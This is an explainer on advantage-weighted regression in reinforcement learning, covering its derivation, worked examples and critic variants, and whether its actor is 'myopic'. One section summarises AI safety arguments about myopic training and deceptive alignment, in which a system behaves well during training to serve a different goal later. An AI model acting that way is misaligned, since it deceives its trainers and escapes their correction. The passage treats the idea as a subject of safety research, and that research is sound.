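# Where long-horizon credit assignment happens in advantage-weighted regression, and whether its actor is myopic

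## The actor, the critic and two meanings of "myopic"

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Peng, Kumar and colleagues introduced it in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) as a simple method that needs only two supervised-learning steps. One step estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The other fits the program's behaviour to a record of past actions, giving more weight to actions that turned out better than average. They used AWR to train, among other things, a simulated humanoid to do a spinning kick and a simulated dog to canter.

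The step that fits AWR's actor handles one recorded decision at a time. This interests some AI safety researchers, who have hoped that a "myopic" system, one concerned only with the present step, would be less dangerous than one that plans ahead. It is not obvious that AWR is myopic in this sense, or that this would imply anything about safety if it were.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step, the agent (the program that acts) takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. A policy maps each state to probabilities over actions. The actor is the policy that AWR trains.

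Suppose a home baker who makes sourdough can either feed the starter in the evening or go straight to bed. The starter is the live culture that makes the dough rise. Feeding it is a small nuisance, so its reward is −1, while going to bed has a reward of 0. The baker mixes the dough in the morning, for a reward of 0 either way, and takes the loaf out at noon. The loaf is good and worth 10 if the baker fed the starter, but flat and worth only 2 otherwise. Feeding the starter therefore lowers the evening's reward by 1 and raises the reward two steps later by 8.

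The return adds up the rewards from a given moment onward and counts later ones for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an evening of feeding has a return of −1 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1, and an evening without it has 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. With γ = 0, only the evening's reward counts, so going to bed is better, with a return of 0 rather than −1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, calls an agent with a discount factor of zero "completely myopic". Murphy also interprets a discount factor of γ as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore acts as if it expected about a hundred more steps.

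A small example from Murphy shows how much depends on γ. An agent moves up or down a corridor of five squares. The episode ends at either end, and the only reward is 1, for entering the goal at the bottom square. With γ = 0, moving into the goal from the neighbouring square is worth 1 and every other move is worth 0, so an agent further away has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 1, both directions are worth 1 from the middle square, because an agent that moves the wrong way can turn round and still collect the full reward. With γ = 0.9, moving towards the goal is worth 1, 0.9 or 0.81, depending on the distance, so the shortest route is best.

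Three quantities build on the return. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the baker feeds the starter on half of all evenings. The value of an evening is then the average of 7.1 and 1.62, which is 4.36, so the advantage is +2.74 for feeding and −2.74 for going to bed. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action. An advantage therefore measures how good an action is relative to the others available in that state, without including how good the state itself is.

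In practice, the agent has to learn these values from experience. The critic is the learned estimate of future return used to train the actor.

### Two ways to assign credit

Unlike the baker, who knows that the starter matters, a learning program has only the sequence of states, actions and rewards from which to work out which earlier action deserves credit for the loaf. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace this credit assignment problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. They say the problem is hard because feedback comes late, is noisy and carries little information about its causes, which makes it difficult to tell whether a good outcome resulted from the program's actions or from luck.

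Their own illustration is a tiny task in which the agent makes several choices in a row but the opening choice alone decides whether it reaches the reward. Every action on a successful path comes before the reward, and an undiscounted return therefore gives each of them the same score, including those that made no difference. The advantage sorts them out. Once the opening choice is past, the alternatives in each state lead to the same result, their advantages are zero, and all the credit falls on the action that decided the matter. (That holds for exact advantages. A learned estimate can get it wrong.)

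The two basic ways to obtain the estimates are Monte Carlo methods and temporal-difference learning, which the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as the foundational paradigms of the field.

A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends, then moves its estimate for each state towards the full return, which is the sum of the rewards actually received. In the same way, the baker waits until the loaf is out of the oven to judge the evening's work. The return contains no guesses, but it includes the effects of every accident along the way, such as a cold kitchen or a bad bag of flour. Murphy notes that these estimates vary a great deal between episodes, and that the method has trouble with tasks that never end.

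Temporal-difference learning computes a target after a single step by adding the reward just received to the discounted value estimate for the next state, r + γV(s′). Fitting an estimate to a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. For example, an experienced baker who finds the starter bubbling in the morning already values that state at 9, which is the value of the coming loaf discounted by one step. The target for feeding the starter is then −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, the same figure as before, but the baker can compute it before baking the bread.

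The estimate for the morning has to be right, though. A beginner who still values a bubbling starter at 0 gets a target of −1, and would wrongly conclude that feeding is a waste of effort. The morning's value has to reflect the loaf before the evening's value can. Murphy shows the same process in the corridor with Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that estimates action values. After the first episode that reaches the goal, the agent has learned only that the last move is worth 1. After the next episode, the move before it has a value of 0.9, and after a third, the move at the start has a value of 0.81. Murphy also warns that bootstrapping can diverge when the estimator is a neural network, so that the values never settle. Many methods combine the two forms by counting real rewards for a few steps and using an estimate for the remainder.

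However the estimate is computed, it is attached to the present state and action but concerns what happens later. Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning "a signal dependent on the future into one dependent only on the present", and AWR relies on this conversion.

### Why the actor's loss looks short-sighted

Suppose the baker has kept a diary with one entry per decision, recording the situation and what the baker did. Plain imitation learning would fit an actor to the diary by making the recorded actions as probable as possible, with every entry counting equally. The actor would then feed the starter on half of all evenings, as the baker did.

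Weighted regression differs from unweighted regression only in multiplying each entry's contribution to the loss by a weight. In AWR, that weight grows exponentially with the advantage. Evenings when the baker fed the starter now count more than evenings when the baker went to bed, so the fitted actor feeds the starter more often than the baker did. This is still supervised learning on recorded actions, so Murphy describes this step of AWR as weighted maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded actions probable, with more weight on those with higher advantages.

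Each term of this loss contains one state, one action and one weight, with no next state, later reward or discount factor. Once the weights are computed, shuffling the terms would not change the fit. Peng and colleagues do something close to this by drawing states uniformly from a store of past experience, regardless of where in an episode each one occurred.

Taken alone, the actor's regression resembles a much simpler problem, the contextual bandit, in which an action affects the reward but not the situation that comes next. Murphy's example is a system that picks an advertisement for a web page. Its choice may affect whether the visitor clicks, but not which page it handles next. Sourdough is different because the evening's choice determines what sort of morning follows. The actor's regression can ignore this effect only because the numbers in the margin, which come from returns or from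 a critic, already account for it, including how the loaf turns out at noon.

### Training for the present and thinking about the present

"Myopic" can describe how someone trained an agent or how the agent chooses, and the two come apart easily.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defined myopic training in 2020 as training with a discount factor of zero, which maximises only the signal received for the current step. Such training can still produce useful long-term behaviour, but only if the signal for each step already includes a judgement of what the action will lead to, for instance from an overseer who approves or disapproves of it. AWR is hard to classify under this definition. The method as a whole is myopic training only if its designer sets the discount factor to zero, because its returns otherwise include rewards from later steps. But the actor's regression looks like myopic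 training if the weight is treated as the signal.

A trained agent has myopic cognition if it chooses actions without reasoning from their long-term consequences. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger wrote with one co-author, argues that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not enough to guarantee it. The essay also acknowledges that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely. It uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for whatever the agent itself tries to maximise. Myopic training limits the rewards that count, but it shapes the agent's utility only indirectly, and myopic cognition would require a limit on that utility.

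As an analogy, suppose a baking teacher marks an apprentice's work every evening, based on how well the bread is likely to turn out. The training is myopic because the marks are per-step signals, but one apprentice may earn them by picturing tomorrow's loaf and another by following a routine. Conversely, a baker who learned over many years from the bread itself may now feed the starter out of habit, without thinking about the loaf. On an ordinary evening, an observer would see all three do the same thing.

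The hope is that a myopic agent would be safer, because an agent that is indifferent to later steps has no reason to prepare for them. It has nothing to gain from gathering resources to use next month, or from winning an overseer's trust in order to exploit it later. Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, where a system behaves as its trainers want during training because that serves a different goal later. On this account, a deceptive agent gives up something now for more in the future, so an agent that never makes such trades would have no incentive to deceive.

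The essay illustrates the idea with a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses it. An agent that discounts the next episode by γ compares 1 with 10γ, and doesn't press if γ exceeds 0.1. Not pressing represents deception in this example, because the agent accepts less now in order to have more later. Hubinger therefore wants agents that reliably press the button, even though not pressing looks like the sensible choice.

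The essay also gives a less abstract example, in which an agent's goal is to imitate a human. If the agent cared about later steps, it might give the human a simple plan today, because a human carrying out a simple plan will be easier to imitate tomorrow. An agent that cares only about imitating well now has no reason to do this. The essay does not treat myopia as a guarantee of safety, however. A myopic agent's immediate goal could itself be harmful, or could simply be "do not press the button".

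Both hopes were about agents that ignore the future, either because their training gave no credit for later outcomes or because they do not reason about them. An AWR actor is harder to classify because its loss handles one decision at a time but weights each one by how well things went long afterwards. If we call such an actor "myopic", can we conclude anything about its safety?

One answer is that it does not, because if the signal for each step already scores actions by their long-run value, training favours the same behaviour as ordinary long-horizon training and carries the same dangers. Another is that safety depends on where the signal's estimate of long-run value comes from, because a score based on observed outcomes can reward a harmful strategy that an overseer judging each action in advance would not have approved. A third answer depends on whether the trained actor itself reasons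 about the future when it chooses actions, rather than on the training signal.

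## How long-term consequences enter the actor's weights

In AWR, later steps affect the actor only through the weight on each recorded decision. Peng and colleagues derived the exponential form of that weight from a constrained optimisation problem. Their derivation reduces the actor's problem to a single decision, but later rewards still affect the weight because the advantage already includes them.

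A task with one choice can illustrate the steps numerically. In the starting state, s₀, the agent can take or wait. Taking gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, s₁, where the only action gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. The recorded data come from a policy that takes 80% of the time and waits 20%.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the action value is 1 for taking and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for waiting. The value of s₀ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 1.34. The advantages are therefore −0.34 for taking and +1.36 for waiting.

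### Improvement over the recorded behaviour

Let μ be the behaviour policy, which produced the data, and π the new policy. J(π) is the expected return of an episode under π. AWR sets out to maximise the expected improvement:

η(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that this difference equals a sum of advantages:

η(π) = E[A^μ(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a drawn from π

E is an average, and d_π measures how often π visits each state, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. These weighted visit counts do not add up to 1, so the average over d_π is strictly a weighted sum. A^μ(s, a) is the advantage under the behaviour policy.

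The proof uses the fact that, on average, an advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. If we add up the discounted advantages along an episode, each γV(s′) cancels against the −V(s) of the following step, leaving only the discounted rewards minus the value of the first state. For an episode in which the agent waits, the sum is (0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1.34) + 0.9 × (3 − 3) = 1.36, which is the return of 2.7 minus the 1.34 that the old policy earns on average.

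The formula has a practical drawback, because nobody knows which states π will visit until π has run. Peng and colleagues therefore replace d_π with d_μ, the states that the behaviour policy visited:

η̂(π) = E[A^μ(s, a)], with s drawn from d_μ and a drawn from π

This surrogate objective reduces the actor's problem to a single decision in each state. It holds the distribution of states fixed whatever π does, although changing behaviour in one state actually alters which states come next. An optimiser can therefore treat each state separately. Later rewards still count, because A^μ includes them, but the surrogate leaves out the combined effect of changing several decisions at once.

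*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) describes AWR as one of a group of methods in which the policy objective covers a single step and the value or advantage estimates account for the dependence between steps. The paper also constructs a more general objective that couples k consecutive decisions, and AWR's objective is the case k = 1.

The surrogate is a good approximation when π stays close to μ. In the take-or-wait task it is exact, because every episode starts in s₀ and there is no choice to make in s₁.

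### The constraint and its solution

To keep π close to μ, Peng and colleagues limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(π‖μ) = Σₐ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / μ(a|s)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on actions that were rare under μ. A policy that always waits has a divergence of about 1.61 from the recorded behaviour, while one that waits 58% of the time has a divergence of about 0.34.

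The constraint says that the average divergence over the recorded states may not exceed some limit ε. A standard technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, turns this limit into a penalty. In each state, the problem is then to choose probabilities that add up to 1 and maximise

Σₐ π(a|s) A^μ(s, a) − β D_KL(π‖μ)

The multiplier β is the temperature, and it acts as a price, in units of return, for each unit of divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

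log π(a|s) = log μ(a|s) + A^μ(s, a)/β + a constant

Taking exponentials of both sides gives the best policy:

π\*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A^μ(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

We divide each action's advantage by the temperature, take the exponential, and multiply the result by the action's recorded probability. We then divide by Z(s), which makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1.

With β = 1, taking gets 0.8 × e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.57 and waiting gets 0.2 × e^(1.36) ≈ 0.78. After rescaling, the probability of waiting is 0.78 / (0.57 + 0.78) ≈ 0.58, up from 0.20.

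Because of the penalty, the optimal policy waits only 58% of the time, although waiting is clearly better. This policy has an expected advantage of 0.64 and a penalty of 0.34, for a net score of 0.30, the highest possible. A policy that always waits has an expected advantage of 1.36 but a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of −0.25, while one that copies the data scores 0.

A lower temperature weakens the penalty for diverging from the behavior policy and moves more probability to the better action. *CAWR* (2025), which proposes a variant of AWR for corrupted data, notes that as the temperature goes to infinity, every weight goes to 1 and the method becomes plain imitation.

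### From the best policy to a loss

The formula for π\* gives a separate answer for each state, but the actor is usually a neural network, whose parameters θ affect many states at once. The last step is therefore to find the network whose probabilities come closest to π\*. Peng and colleagues minimise D_KL(π\*‖π_θ), averaged over the recorded states. The only part of this divergence that depends on θ is

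−Σₐ π\*(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)

Substituting the formula for π\* turns this into an average over actions drawn from μ. The data already contain such actions, so nobody has to sample new ones. The result is the weighted regression that trains the actor:

L(θ) = −E[w(s, a) log π_θ(a|s)], with w(s, a) = exp(A^μ(s, a)/β)

Here s and a come from the record. Without w(s, a), this would be plain imitation.

Peng and colleagues leave out Z(s) in this step. This changes which states matter most when the network has to compromise between them, but makes no difference if the actor is flexible enough to fit every state exactly.

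The value V(s) inside the advantage is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels against Z(s) in the formula for π\*, and exponentiated returns would give the same policy as exponentiated advantages. But in Peng and colleagues' experiments, AWR performed noticeably worse without V(s). A plausible reason is that states with high returns would then dominate the regression. At their temperature of 0.05, a state whose value is 1 higher than another's would get weights about 500 million times as large, before any cap.

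The derivation has been applied beyond simulated robots. *ALOE* (2026) uses it for robot policies that take images and instructions as input. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) uses it for a language model that learns to ask clarifying questions, where the state is a prompt and the actions are candidate responses. Each turn of the conversation gets its own advantage, rather than one score for the whole conversation.

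### One round of the algorithm

AWR alternates between collecting experience and fitting its two networks. One round goes as follows, with the settings from Peng and colleagues' benchmark experiments:

1. The current actor acts in the environment for about 2,000 steps. The program adds these steps to a replay buffer, a store that holds the 50,000 most recent ones.
2. The program computes a return target R for each stored step.
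3. The critic takes 200 gradient steps to reduce the squared error (R − V(s))², so that V(s) approaches the average return from each state.
4. The program computes each weight as exp((R − V(s))/β), with β fixed at 0.05, and replaces any weight above 20 with 20.
5. The actor takes 1,000 gradient steps on the weighted regression, each with a random sample of 256 decisions from the buffer.

The new actor then collects the next batch. In the actual program, the second and fourth steps happen while the networks train, but separating them makes the dependencies easier to see.

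The targets in the second step could simply be the observed returns, as in a Monte Carlo method. Peng and colleagues got somewhat better results from TD(λ), which mixes observed rewards with the critic's estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the target is the full observed return, and at λ = 0 it is the one-step temporal-difference target. "Advantage-Weighted Regression" used λ = 0.95, so the target relies mostly on observed rewards, and took the value function V from the previous round.

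Suppose the critic is new and estimates the value of s₁ as 0. With λ = 0.95, the target for waiting is 0.9 × (0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 3) ≈ 2.57, close to the true 2.7. With λ = 0, the target is 0, so the first fit would push the actor away from waiting even though the discount factor is 0.9.

The fixed temperature and the cap on the weights depart from the derivation. In principle, β should vary so that the divergence matches the chosen limit ε, but Peng and colleagues found that a constant worked well enough. The cap prevents a few enormous weights from destabilising training, but it also gives all very good actions the same weight. Unless the program rescales advantages first, a weight at β = 0.05 reaches the cap of 20 when the advantage is about 0.15, so an action with an advantage of 0.2 counts as much as one with an advantage of 5. The proof in *ALOE* that the regression solves the constrained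 problem therefore covers only weights without a cap.

A third departure is that the algorithm puts the return from a single episode in the exponent, whereas the derivation uses the action's *expected* return. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the weights, although the method worked well in their experiments. The bias can favour a risky action over a safer one with a higher expected return.

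If s₁ gives a reward of 3 only a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, waiting is worth 0.675 on average, less than the 1 from taking. With Monte Carlo returns and β = 1, however, the average of the exponentiated returns is ¼e^(2.7) + ¾e⁰ ≈ 4.47 for waiting and e¹ ≈ 2.72 for taking. The fit therefore raises the probability of waiting from 0.20 to about 0.29, even though waiting is now the worse choice. A critic that first estimates the average return of each action would avoid this mistake.

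### The discount factor and the constant weight

Only the second of the five steps in a round uses the discount factor. The program uses the targets from that step twice, first to fit the critic V(s) and then to compute R − V(s) for the weight.

γ appears in one other place in the derivation, the visit counts d_μ, where it gives early states more weight. Peng and colleagues dropped this discount by sampling states uniformly. Keeping it would have scaled the weights of all actions in a state by the same amount, which would not affect the choice between them for an actor that can fit each state exactly.

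The actor's update also treats the weight as a constant. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, write AWR out as individual gradient steps, and their version makes this easy to see. One line computes the weight w from the return and the critic's estimate. The next line changes the actor's parameters:

θ ← θ + α w ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

Here α is the step size, and ∇ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction that moves the parameters to make the recorded action more probable. The weight determines how far to move. The update does not differentiate through the weight, so it does not calculate how changing the actor would change later rewards.

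The open-source reinforcement-learning library d3rlpy implements AWR with the same division. The function that updates the actor takes observations, actions and precomputed weights as inputs. It does not take the discount factor, which is set for the algorithm as a whole and defaults to 0.99.

We can therefore change the method's horizon without changing the actor's loss or the data. Suppose we train two actors on the same record of taking and waiting, with β = 1, and vary only the discount factor in the critic's targets.

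| | Take, γ = 0.9 | Wait, γ = 0.9 | Take, γ = 0 | Wait, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Action value | 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.34 | 1.36 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Weight | 0.71 | 3.90 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Share × weight | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| New probability | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Unweighted imitation would leave the probability of waiting at 0.20. Advantage weighting raises it to about 0.58 with a discount factor of 0.9 and lowers it to about 0.08 with a discount factor of 0. The two actors learned from the same decisions through the same loss function, so no one could tell from that function alone which actor would wait.

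At a discount factor of one third, waiting is worth ⅓ × 3 = 1, the same as taking, so both advantages are 0 and the actor copies the data. The actor waits more often than in the data if the discount factor is higher, and less often if it is lower.

### What further rounds add

A single fit moves the actor a limited distance from the recorded behaviour. Repeating the fit on the same data does not move it further, because the formula for π\* starts from μ each time. With the original record and γ = 0.9, the result is 0.58 however often the program solves the regression.

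Further progress requires fresh data. Suppose the new actor, which waits 58% of the time, plays many new episodes, and the program discards the old ones. The value of s₀ is now 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 2.7 ≈ 1.98, because the policy being evaluated is better. The advantage of waiting shrinks to about 0.72, and the advantage of taking drops to about −0.98. A second fit raises the probability of waiting to about 0.88, and a third, again on fresh data, raises it to about 0.98.

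| Round | Waiting in the data | Value of s₀ | Advantage of waiting | Waiting after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.98 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The advantage of waiting shrinks, but each fit still multiplies the odds of waiting (its probability divided by that of taking) by e^(1.7) ≈ 5.5, because the two action values always differ by 1.7. Repeated fitting makes whichever action has the higher critic target more likely. With a discount factor of 0, waiting would therefore become rarer in each round, its probability falling to about 0.03 after the second fit and 0.01 after the third.

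In this task, a lower temperature could replace the extra rounds. A single fit with β = ⅓ would also multiply the odds by e^(5.1) and reach a probability of 0.98, because the value of waiting does not depend on how the actor behaves later. In most tasks it does, and repeated rounds then achieve what no single fit can.

This happens because A^μ is calculated as if the agent returns to its old behaviour after the action. If the old behaviour misses a good later reward, the action that leads towards that reward looks bad. Deshmukh and colleagues built a test case of this kind, the Risky Corridor. In the first state, going left gives a reward of −20 and going right gives 3. Going right then leads to a further reward of 1, while going left leads to a second choice, between rewards of 100 and −80. The best plan is to go left and collect the 100, for a total of 80.

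Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses at random, and rewards are not discounted. The second choice is then worth (100 − 80)/2 = 10 on average, so going left is worth −20 + 10 = −10, while going right is worth 4. The advantages are −7 for going left and +7 for going right. Fitting the actor to these data therefore makes going left less likely, although it is the best opening move. Lowering the temperature reduces its probability further.

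But the same fit also improves the second choice, where the two actions differ by 180. With β = 20, the first round lowers the probability of going left from 0.5 to about 0.33 but raises that of picking the 100 to nearly 1. When the new actor collects fresh data, going left almost always leads to the 100 and is worth about 80. The second fit then raises the probability of going left to about 0.96.

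The first decision gets credit for the reward of 100 only after the actor has learned to collect it. One fit can assign credit over many steps, but that credit is calculated as if the old policy chooses all later actions. Over repeated rounds, the policy choosing those actions improves. This depends on the actor still going left often enough to produce data about that choice. At a very low temperature, the first fit could make the actor almost never go left.

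Deshmukh and colleagues ran the experiment with learned estimates, 32 episodes per round and 100 random seeds. AWR's actor first moved away from the left-hand path and then recovered, as did the actors of PPO and TRPO, two widely used policy-gradient methods. AWR took 2.09 rounds on average to reach 90% of the best possible improvement over random play, compared with 3.13 for TRPO and 3.29 for PPO. The researchers' own method, which optimised both decisions together, took 1.38 rounds. All four ended close to the best policy, so in this small task the single-step objective slowed learning somewhat but did little harm to the final result.

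They also lengthened the corridor into a chain of four to six decisions and compared their method with PPO, but this time not with AWR. PPO's average time to reach 90% grew from 3.9 rounds to 9.4, which they attribute to its single-step objective. But when they restricted their method to a single step, it took 1.3 rounds on the chain of four, 5.7 on the chain of five and only 1.6 on the chain of six. This makes their explanation doubtful, and something else about PPO must account for much of its slowdown.

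Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that repeated rounds of reward-weighted regression, AWR's predecessor, eventually lead to the best policy when the returns themselves are the weights. If all rewards are positive, each round multiplies an action's probability by Q(s, a)/V(s). The value of a state then never falls from one round to the next, and it rises whenever the available actions differ in value. With these weights, the probability of waiting in the take-or-wait task would rise from 0.20 to about 0.40, 0.65 and 0.83 over three rounds, more slowly than with AWR.

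That proof does not extend to AWR's exponential weights. Štrupl and colleagues show that transforming rewards exponentially can change which policy is best, contrary to an earlier claim. The gamble above, where single returns made the worse action look better, is a simple example of this problem.

If the exponent contains exact action values, AWR's position is better. V(s) cancels, and each round on fresh data becomes

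new π(a|s) ∝ old π(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This is also the update of natural policy gradient, a method that measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) points out that researchers in online learning know the same rule as multiplicative weights. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) contains a proof that its rounds approach the best policy, at a rate that does not depend on the number of states or actions. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, a constant step size is enough for this result. In AWR, that corresponds to a fixed temperature.

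In practice, AWR departs from these conditions because its values are estimates, its actor is a network that cannot fit every state exactly, and its data are only partly fresh. Each new batch of 2,000 steps makes up about 4% of a full buffer and stays there for about 25 rounds, so the behaviour policy μ is a mixture of many past actors.

Older data slow the process down. If the second round of the take-or-wait example used equal amounts of old and new data, waiting would make up 39% of the record instead of 58%, and the fit would reach 0.78 instead of 0.88. Peng and colleagues found that larger replay buffers made training more stable but could also slow progress. They left the convergence of AWR with a replay buffer for future work.

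## Which component assigns credit in each version of the method

In some advantage-weighted methods, a bootstrapped critic does all the long-horizon credit assignment, and the actor only copies the actions the critic scores highly. But reward-weighted regression has no critic, AWR gets part of its long-horizon credit directly from observed rewards, and in a variant called AWAC the actor helps determine what the critic learns.

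A small change to the take-or-wait task shows how the versions differ. As before, the recorded policy takes the reward of 1 in 80% of episodes and waits in the other 20%, and the discount factor is 0.9. The choice in s₁ is now between rewards of 3 and 0, and the recorded policy picks the 3 only 10% of the time. The best plan is to wait and then pick the 3, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But if the recorded policy makes the choice in s₁, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27, less than the 1 from taking. The calculations below use this record, exact estimates and a temperature of 1.

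### Observed returns, with and without a baseline

Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, weights each recorded action by the return that followed it, or by an increasing function of that return. An early action gets credit for a late reward because the return includes that reward. The method doesn't estimate values, so its actor can learn from long-term consequences without a critic. In the example, using plain returns as weights lowers the probability of waiting from 0.20 to 0.06, because most of the recorded episodes that waited ended with no reward.

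AWR subtracts a learned baseline, V(s), which does not affect the comparison between actions in the same state. So if AWR's targets are full returns, the return contains all the information about what followed an action.

AWR's critic assigns more of the credit when the targets come from TD(λ), and in long tasks it can assign most of the long-range credit. With λ = 0.95, observed rewards dominate the target in a two-step task, but not in a long one. A reward n steps ahead directly contributes only 0.95ⁿ of its discounted value to the target, which is less than half from 14 steps onward, and the critic's estimates have to supply the rest. If the discount factor is 0.99 and every step of an endless task gives the same reward, observed rewards make up only about 17% of the target.

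With full returns, AWR lowers the probability of waiting only slightly, to 0.18. Exponentiating single returns gives extra weight to the rare episodes that ended with the 3. The same bias made a bad gamble look attractive earlier, but here it happens to push in the right direction.

### Whose later choices the critic values

AWR can correct a mistaken estimate by collecting new experience. This is impossible in offline reinforcement learning, because the program learns from a fixed record and never acts during training. It therefore matters much more which policy's later actions the critic evaluates.

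*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener et al., 2021) studies one-step methods, which improve on the behaviour policy only once. These methods first fit a critic to the behaviour policy's action values, using temporal-difference targets, and then fit an actor to that critic. One version in the paper uses the same exponential weights as AWR.

The critic here is bootstrapped, and the actor has no effect on it. The critic predicts the return if the *behaviour policy* makes every later choice, so it assigns waiting a value of 0.27, and the actor's probability of waiting falls to 0.11.

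The same fit raises the actor's probability of picking the 3 in s₁ from 0.10 to 0.69. For an agent that follows this actor in s₁, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.69 × 3 ≈ 1.86, nearly twice as much as taking, yet the actor has learned to avoid waiting. In the Risky Corridor, fresh data solved this problem in the next round, but a one-step method stops after the first.

AWAC, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses the problem by changing the critic. Kozakowski and colleagues describe it as AWR with a learned action-value function in place of the state-value critic. That function estimates returns under the current actor, so each target has the form

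r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

where π is the actor that the program is training. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) uses the same kind of target and estimates the sum by sampling 20 actions from the current policy.

In the example, an actor that picks the 3 more often in s₁ raises the value of waiting in s₀. Once the two networks converge, the critic's estimate for waiting is 1.86 and the actor waits 37% of the time. AWAC's critic calculates long-term value using the actor's action probabilities, so long-horizon credit assignment depends on both networks.

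This feedback can also compound the critic's errors. The actor may choose actions that are rare in the record, where the critic's estimates are poor. If it learns to prefer an action that the critic overvalues, the next set of targets spreads the mistake to earlier states, and a fixed record has no new data to correct it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, if such errors depend only on the data, they behave like additional rewards, so repeated improvement trains the actor to collect the errors along with the real rewards.

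Their experiments on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots, suggest that this matters in practice. They kept the actor close to the data with a KL penalty. On recordings of a moderately skilled one-legged hopper, the one-step method scored 83.3, compared with 53.0 and 54.2 for two versions that kept re-estimating the critic for new actors. On recordings of random behaviour by a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, however, the best published iterative method scored 35.4, while none of the one-step methods exceeded 6.9.

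Random data cover more of the possible actions, which reduces the critic's errors. But they also come from a policy whose later choices are poor, so its values are a bad estimate of what a better policy could achieve. A small grid-world experiment in the same paper gave similar results. One step of improvement often beat several when the data covered the noisy states thinly, but several steps did much better when the behaviour policy covered those states well.

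### Implicit Q-learning

IQL is an attempt to value better later choices without putting the actor in the loop. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train two value functions, one for states and one for actions, with two losses:

L_V = E[ℓ_τ(Q(s, a) − V(s))]

L_Q = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

All the states, actions and rewards come from the record. The function ℓ_τ is an asymmetric squared error that multiplies u² by τ when u is positive and by 1 − τ when u is negative, where τ is between 0 and 1.

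With τ = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates of an action's value count equally, and V(s) approaches the average value of the recorded actions. With τ = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so V(s) moves towards the value of the better actions. The resulting V(s) is called an expectile.

In s₁, one recorded action is worth 3 and accounts for 10% of the data, while the other is worth 0 and accounts for 90%. The best fit balances the two weighted errors:

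τ × 0.1 × (3 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × V

At τ = 0.9, the solution is V = 1.5, five times the average of 0.3. The second loss then passes this value back to the earlier choice, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

| τ | Value of s₁ | Value of waiting | Probability of waiting after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 2.75 | 2.48 | 0.52 |
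| approaching 1 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.58 |

At τ = 0.5 the critic is the same as a one-step critic, and the actor learns to wait less often than in the record. Near τ = 1 the critic is close to optimal, and the actor learns to wait much more often. Both actors have the same loss, data and discount factor. The switch happens at τ ≈ 0.84, between the two settings Kostrikov and colleagues used in their main experiments, 0.7 for simulated locomotion and 0.9 for mazes.

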